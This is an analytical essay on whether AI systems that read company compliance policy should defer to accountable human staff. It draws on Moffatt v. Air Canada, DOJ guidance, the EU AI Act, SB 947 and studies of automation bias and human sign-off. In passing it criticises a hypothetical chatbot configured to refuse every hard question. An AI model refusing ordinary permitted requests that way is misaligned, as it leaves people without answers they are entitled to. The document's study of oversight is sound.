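The entitlement version gives the AI system a reason to follow compliance staff's current rulings, but it doesn't show that the company should keep the same people in charge of them. A board can take back the authority it gave, and if the system reads policy much better than the staff do, the board has a good reason to let it decide some questions. Ramp's customers do this when they let Ramp's agent approve expenses without review. A person can still answer for the decision to rely on the agent, though she may know nothing about any particular expense claim.

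### A chatbot's answer about bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot that misstated the airline's policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. It also linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy didn't apply to requests made after travel.

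Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

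Legal commentators have been cautious about the decision. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and rather superficially analyzed. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a small step beyond earlier cases on responsibility for pre-programmed tools. The case also involved a customer buying a ticket, which differs from an employee asking an internal chatbot about a gift. Still, it is hard to deny that a company that provides a chatbot to explain its policy is responsible for the chatbot's answers.

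The employees who refused Moffatt's refund appear to have read the policy correctly, and the airline still had to pay because its chatbot had given a different answer. A company therefore takes a risk when it lets an AI system and its staff give conflicting readings, whichever is right.

The award also shows that being accurate is different from having the authority to decide. Rivers made two $10 errors, both in Air Canada's favor. By his own figures, the tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares was $464.23, not $474.23, so the damages should have been $670.88 instead of $650.88. A spreadsheet would have added the numbers correctly, but it could not have changed the order.

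### What the law asks of companies and their officers

In *Moffatt* the company was held responsible for its chatbot, and American prosecutors also look first to the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 guidance lists questions that prosecutors apply case by case, including whether a company has controls to keep its AI trustworthy and limited to its intended purpose, and how it measures the accuracy of its data models. The guidance doesn't require compliance staff to read policy better than software does. If a company has outsourced compliance work, prosecutors ask who oversees the outside firm, which would be a sensible question about an AI vendor too.

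Many of the questions concern authority. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff are senior enough, whether they can go directly to the board, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns. They also ask whether employees who can approve transactions know when to escalate a problem. A company whose AI system had approved a supplier's gifts despite a compliance ruling against them would have trouble giving good answers.

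A company's cooperation with prosecutors doesn't protect its employees. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, the Justice Department's March 2026 policy offers leniency to companies that promptly report their own crimes, but it does not cover individuals and continues to emphasize their accountability.

Officers can also owe a duty to the company itself. David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders sued him on the company's behalf, claiming that he had ignored warnings about sexual harassment, including two rounds of coordinated complaints to a federal agency. *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision, allowed the claim to go ahead because officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Jaeger (2023) reported in *Compliance Week* that the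 duty extends to chief compliance officers.

The standard is much easier to meet than "read the policy correctly". According to the published summary of the opinion, an officer is liable only for bad faith, such as consciously failing to set up a way of getting information or consciously ignoring red flags. An officer who honestly misclassifies a conference pass has done neither. But if an AI system reports that her rulings let one supplier pay for trips for the same three buyers every quarter, and she deletes the reports unread, those reports could be the red flags in a later lawsuit. An AI system that records its objections may therefore increase the officer's accountability, even though it has none itself.

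The McDonald's case never reached trial. On March 1, the same judge dismissed the claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) because the shareholders had not asked the board to sue Fairhurst and could not show that asking would have been futile. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) suggests that the dismissal casts doubt on the January opinion's weight as precedent.

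Outsiders often struggle to work out who in an organization is responsible, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime addresses this by having financial firms name the senior manager responsible for each main area, including compliance. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the manager, provided they show that she failed to take steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 because, as chief information officer of TSB Bank, he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise outsourcing during a disastrous move to a new computer system. A manager who relied on a vendor's assurances about a policy assistant, and never tested it, could face a similar penalty.

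### Laws that require a person

Some laws go further and require human involvement. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to monitor workers or to decide on promotion and dismissal. A chatbot that explains the gift policy probably isn't high-risk, but a system that recommends firing an employee for accepting the pass probably is. Under Articles 14 and 26 of the Act, the people who oversee such a system must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must be able to disregard or reverse its output. These requirements apply whether or not the overseers are more accurate than the system.

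Companies have longer to prepare than the Act originally gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

California's legislature has approved a narrower rule on discipline, SB 947. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), it would be the first such law in the United States. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, gives July 1, 2027, as its starting date if he signs it.

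The bill would prohibit employers from disciplining or firing a worker solely on the output of an automated system. If an employer relied primarily on such output, a person would have to corroborate it with the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If the person couldn't, the employer could not rely on it. The worker would also receive a notice naming a contact and have the right to a description of the data about her that the system used. A violation could bring a $500 penalty, and the state's Labor Commissioner could order the worker's reinstatement.

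*SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepts that automated systems can far exceed people in efficiency and scale, but calls it hazardous to rely on them for life-changing decisions without proper oversight. The bill's supporters could argue for human review without claiming that people judge better. Human review serves both versions of the argument, since the reviewer might catch a mistake and the worker gets somebody to question. Reviewers may not catch many mistakes, but even one who always agrees with the system gives the worker a person who can hear her side and change the result.

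None of these rules determines what a gift policy means or who has to interpret it. A company could comply with all of them and still let an AI system answer most policy questions, as long as it kept people in charge where the law requires it.

### Rare penalties, cautious readings and unfair blame

If compliance officers seldom face consequences for a bad ruling, they may be accountable mostly in name. Nobody seems to have counted how often officers lose pay or a job for misreading policy, but it is probably rare, and Delaware's bad-faith standard would excuse honest mistakes. This seriously weakens the argument that accountability makes rulings more accurate, because an officer who expects only one wrong ruling in a thousand to cause her trouble won't spend an extra hour on the conference pass.

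The entitlement version is weakened less, because reversing a ruling is also a consequence. If the board questions ten rulings a year and changes three, it controls how its policy is applied, even if nobody loses a bonus. But a consequence that is possible only in theory isn't enough. A company can check its board minutes to see when directors last asked about a ruling. If they never have, the staff are formally accountable to them but not in practice.

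Consequences can also make officers too cautious, because a wrong approval may end in a scandal while a wrong refusal usually goes unnoticed. Suppose, as before, that wrongly refusing the pass costs the company $400 and wrongly approving it costs $2,000 on average. If p is the chance that the policy permits the pass, refusing has an expected cost of 400p dollars and approving has an expected cost of 2,000(1 − p) dollars. Approving therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 2,000/2,400, or about 83%.

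Now suppose the officer feels the full cost of a wrong approval but only a tenth of the cost of a wrong refusal. She will approve only when p is above 2,000/2,040, or 98%. If a pass is 90% likely to be permitted, she refuses it, which costs the company an expected $360, while approving it would cost an expected $200.

This also affects how much an AI system should believe her. If an officer refuses everything doubtful, her refusal is only weak evidence that a pass is forbidden, but her approval is strong evidence that it is permitted.

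The board can reduce this bias by asking about refusals as well as approvals. For example, it could review twenty refusals a quarter, including some that the AI system would have approved. Replacing the officer with the system wouldn't necessarily help, because the people who configure it can fear blame too. After *Moffatt*, a nervous company might instruct its chatbot to answer every difficult question with "no" or "ask someone else".

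Another objection is that accountability can put blame on people who had no control. Nicodemus writes in *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update* that the Justice Department's questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for their firms' safe use of AI. Yet the technology department may have chosen the system, the vendor may keep secret how it works, and the compliance officer may have no power to switch it off.

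The objection is correct, but it supports moving the blame rather than abandoning accountability. Bovens considers it morally best to judge each person by her own contribution, but he also explains why outsiders often prefer to deal with the organization as a whole. A company can do both by compensating the customer or employee without making her find the culprit, then asking internally who chose the system, who tested it and who ignored the warnings. The compliance officer should answer for her own rulings, and for the system's readings only if she can correct them.

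The same objection counts against letting the system override her. If the system approves a pass that she has forbidden, and the board holds her responsible for gifts, the company has created the unfairness that the objection describes.

### What accountability supports

Accountability is a reason for the AI system to act on a ruling that compliance staff have already made, even if it disagrees, provided the board authorized them to make it and somebody can question and reverse them. The system should therefore apply their ruling on the conference pass, even if it reads the policy better than they do. Staff have no authority to require anything unlawful, because a board can't authorize them to permit it.

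Accountability gives almost no separate support to deference in belief, since whatever it does to officers' accuracy or caution already shows in their record.

When staff have not ruled on a question, the system has no decision to defer to. Accountability then supports at most a duty to refer the question to a person, and that duty shouldn't cover every question. If a company has tested its system on meal claims and accepts responsibility for the results, the system can approve a $30 lunch on its own. But it should refer a case that could lead to discipline, since the employee ought to be able to put her side to someone who can change the outcome. It should also refer a question that the documents leave open, such as how much hospitality is "reasonable", because any figure it chose would amount to a new rule.

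## Whether a person who signs off on an AI reading controls it

A common compromise is to have the AI system read the policies and a named person approve its answer. This is meant to give the company both a good reader and someone to hold responsible. An officer who approves a reading controls it only if she would have rejected it had it been wrong. If she approves right and wrong readings alike, the system has made the decision, even though she signed off on it.

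If the system produces 400 readings a day, an officer who works eight hours without a break has 72 seconds to check each one. That is long enough to confirm that a cited clause exists, but not to search for one the system left out. Reading the four documents about the conference pass properly might take 15 minutes, so checking 400 such readings a day would take 12 or 13 people working full time.

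Some real reviewers have little more time than this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court rules for the debt collector because the debtor never responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Research assistants who applied the researchers' own guidelines took 14 minutes. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases sampled from requests for judgment, though six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Human review can therefore become close to automatic approval even when reviewers have no AI recommendation to rely on.

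### Combining people with AI systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of -0.23. Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

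When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments resemble sign-off fairly closely.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, sign-off works worst once the AI reads policy better than compliance staff do.

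Most of those experiments predate chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and by October 26 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI's score alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task. Still, the pattern is the same as in 2024, even though almost all the studies are different.

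### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

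Whether reviewers catch an AI's mistake can also depend on the direction of the mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them that either another teacher or an AI had assigned it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates in both cases, but corrected overly harsh grades less often when they thought an AI had given them. Teachers who called themselves confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Compliance officers may do the same, and would then miss wrongly refused conference passes more often than wrongly approved ones.

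Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of trusting an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions than without them, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. But they improved when they received contextual information about the patient. This is encouraging for compliance staff, whose main advantage over the system is often knowing a fact about a supplier or a past board decision.

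### Missing clauses and persuasive reasons

A reviewer who checks an answer about policy starts from the provisions the system cited. Suppose the system rejects the conference pass and cites the $100 cap in the code of conduct. The reviewer opens the code, finds the cap and approves the rejection. Neither the system's answer nor the code refers her to the old FAQ that treats passes as training.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls this an error of omission, unlike an invented citation, which is an error of commission. A reviewer can look up a citation, but to find what is missing she has to redo the work. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, concludes that review of the output cannot catch omissions "even in principle". That is slightly too strong, since an officer who remembers the FAQ will notice its absence, though the company is then relying on her memory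 of the policies rather than on the review itself. Williams also finds that New York's rules on AI in court filings treat careful human review as sufficient protection, while the state's legal institutions keep asking for error rates that nobody has measured.

The system's explanation can make the person who signs off more likely to defer to the system. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, looks like human deliberation and so makes the system seem like something one could defer to. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim that displaying the steps always increases deference.

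Experiments give the worry some support. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. Adding written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. With reasoning alone, tutors were wrong on 75% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public on about 80%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI's judgment when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. Showing them two contrasting judgments seemed to reduce this overreliance.

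*AutoAnalysis*, however, found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Both findings could easily be true. If explanations make people follow the AI more often, they will improve average results wherever the AI is usually right, but also make people less likely to catch its mistakes. A company that wants speed and accuracy may accept that tradeoff, but one that relies on the officer as a safeguard should care most about the cases where the AI is wrong.

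### Losing the skill to disagree

An officer who approves readings all day no longer practices finding them. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* on a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies detected abnormalities at a lower rate once the tools were taken away. If reading policy is similar, the officer will gradually forget the obscure documents she would need to notice an omission.

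The evidence from legal work is more encouraging, though it covers a much shorter period. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomized trial with about 100 law students. Those who had used AI to pull together source materials later did better on a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. All the students then used AI to revise their memos, which often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse. These results follow a few hours of help, so they don't show how five years of approving somebody else's answers affects a compliance officer. Newly hired officers are the bigger worry, because they may never build the knowledge that older colleagues may lose.

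### When review does add accuracy

Worledge and colleagues also ran the most relevant trial of legal review. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks each debt case against seven requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why, and highlights the supporting passages in the original files. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Every student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

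Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate across the requirements than unaided students and took about a quarter less time. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. When checking the date of the last payment, for example, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant 87%, and assisted students 88%. The advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant, but assisted students caught most of its mistakes.

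Serious defects were rare, so the trial is weaker evidence about stopping the worst errors. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Assisted students caught nine of these and unaided students caught eight.

Several features of this task probably helped. The students had a fixed list of what each file had to contain, so they could notice if something was missing. The largest gains came where the answer was buried in many pages of evidence, because checking a highlighted passage is much quicker than finding it. The students also had more than twice as long as the court's own staff. A company could copy some of this by having the officer answer a short checklist for every gift question, including whether any FAQ or past ruling mentions this kind of gift. But the officer couldn't tell from a highlighted passage whether an old FAQ outranks a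 ruling.

Dividing the work can also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers helped them a lot when the model was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the model's answers, avoided this imbalance.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, revised in August 2026, reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet also trusted their own information too much. They would have done better by accepting the AI's confident answers. The best design let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimate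 that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

This is a serious argument against having an officer approve everything, but members of the public who check statements online don't have a compliance officer's private knowledge. A system can also be confident and wrong about a clause, as in the taxi example. A company should therefore use the system's confidence to sort cases only if it has checked that confident answers are more accurate on its own policies.

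### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Someone who signs off on an AI reading can end up in this position.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,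 but she objects to treating their mistakes in isolation from a badly designed control room and from managers who had put off repairs.

An officer who sees only the clauses the system cites is in much the same position as those operators. If she approves a gift that turns out to be a bribe, the company can point to her signature, even though someone else decided to give her 72 seconds and no list of the documents the system ignored.

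In a related argument about public agencies, Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are generally unable to do what such policies ask, and that the policies let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm that algorithms cause. Green's 2021 draft surveyed 40 of these policies. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and have to approve it before the agency could go ahead. In a company, the board could review and approve the case instead.

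The debt trial partly answers Green, because the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But it is also the kind of test he wants done before anyone relies on human review. A stronger reply is that his alternative, institutional oversight, can fail in the same way. A board with ten minutes for a technical report on reviewer accuracy may approve it as mechanically as the officer approves readings. Institutional oversight needs directors who can understand the test and are willing to reject the system.

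*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses too much on the person using the AI, whose judgment is only part of what matters in a consequential decision. For an employee accused of taking a bribe, being able to see and contest the AI's reading of the policy may matter more than whether an officer reviewed it carefully before approving it.

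Another possible reply to Elish is that a named officer has a strong motive to demand better tools and will refuse to sign without them, but this works only if she can refuse without risking her job. If she can, she is no longer a crumple zone, so the remedy is to give her control rather than remove her name.

### Making approval real

The simplest improvement is to have the compliance officer approve fewer of the AI's readings. If she spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 with the highest stakes, she needs five hours. The other 380 go out without her approval, and the company should say so instead of attaching her name to them. The company then needs a way to check how good those 380 readings are.

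Each day the officer could take ten of those 380 readings at random and answer the same questions from the documents before seeing the system's answers. This takes another two and a half hours, which fills her day, and it can expose omissions because she searches the documents herself. Over 20 working days she would check 200 readings. If the system makes a particular mistake in 1% of its readings, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one instance. If the mistake affects one reading in a thousand, the chance is only 18%, so the company also needs complaints and appeals to find rare mistakes.

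One known remedy for automatic approval, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. There seems to be no trial of this in a compliance department. In the fact-checking study, combining people's own assessments with the AI's added negligible accuracy once the AI could decide its confident cases alone. Such blind readings are therefore worth the effort mainly as a measurement.

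A second AI system would be cheaper, but it may share the first one's mistakes and may not check thoroughly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written company briefs against the original accounts. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, switching between the two near the point where the costs given in the prompt broke even. All 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

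The company logs every disagreement between the officer and the system, recording both readings, who settled the matter and how. If they differ on a fifth of the blind readings, the officer writes two entries a day, which takes perhaps ten minutes, and an outsider spends additional time settling the disagreements.

A company can also use the log to test an existing sign-off process. If blind readings show that the system is wrong 5% of the time, an officer who reviews 400 readings a day should be rejecting about 20. If she rejects two, she is catching at most a tenth of the errors. The company should repeat the comparison because reviewers' behavior can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. No published test appears to show whether keeping such a log improves decisions.

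Many companies would ask the officer for a written reason only when she overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a ten-minute memo, 20 rejections take more than three hours, and a tired officer will reject fewer readings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements. At one minute each, reasons for 400 approvals would take nearly seven hours, but reasons for only the 20 most important would take 20 minutes.

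Tests of similar measures have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think before accepting AI-written plans and drafts. People missed errors least often with a prompt called "Assumptions" and most often with one called "WhatIf", so the wording of the form matters. Adding paperwork had inconsistent effects on AI reviewers. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), requiring one more figure in the record raised one model's exactly correct decisions from 24 to 34 out of 288 and lowered another's from 23 to 17. A plain warning takes almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received one reported noticing errors in the AI's results, against 81.6% of those who did not.

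A duty to amend would require the company, after an override, to change the text that produced the wrong answer or record why it didn't, within perhaps 30 days. Suppose the system rejects the conference pass and the officer approves it because she knows that the board wants buyers at industry events. Unless the company amends the policy, the system will reject the next pass too, and a different officer may let that rejection stand. An amendment also lets employees read the rule for themselves and lets the board see what its staff have been allowing.

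This duty would take the most work of the four. Drafting an amendment might take an hour, and a change to the code of conduct has to wait for the board. Frequent changes can also create new conflicts between documents. The company could make fewer amendments by grouping overrides by clause, and by correcting the system instead of the policy when the text was already clear. Nobody seems to have tested such a duty, but there is indirect evidence for it. GPT-4.1 applied a company's contract rules more accurately when Malik and colleagues gave it clearer versions of them.
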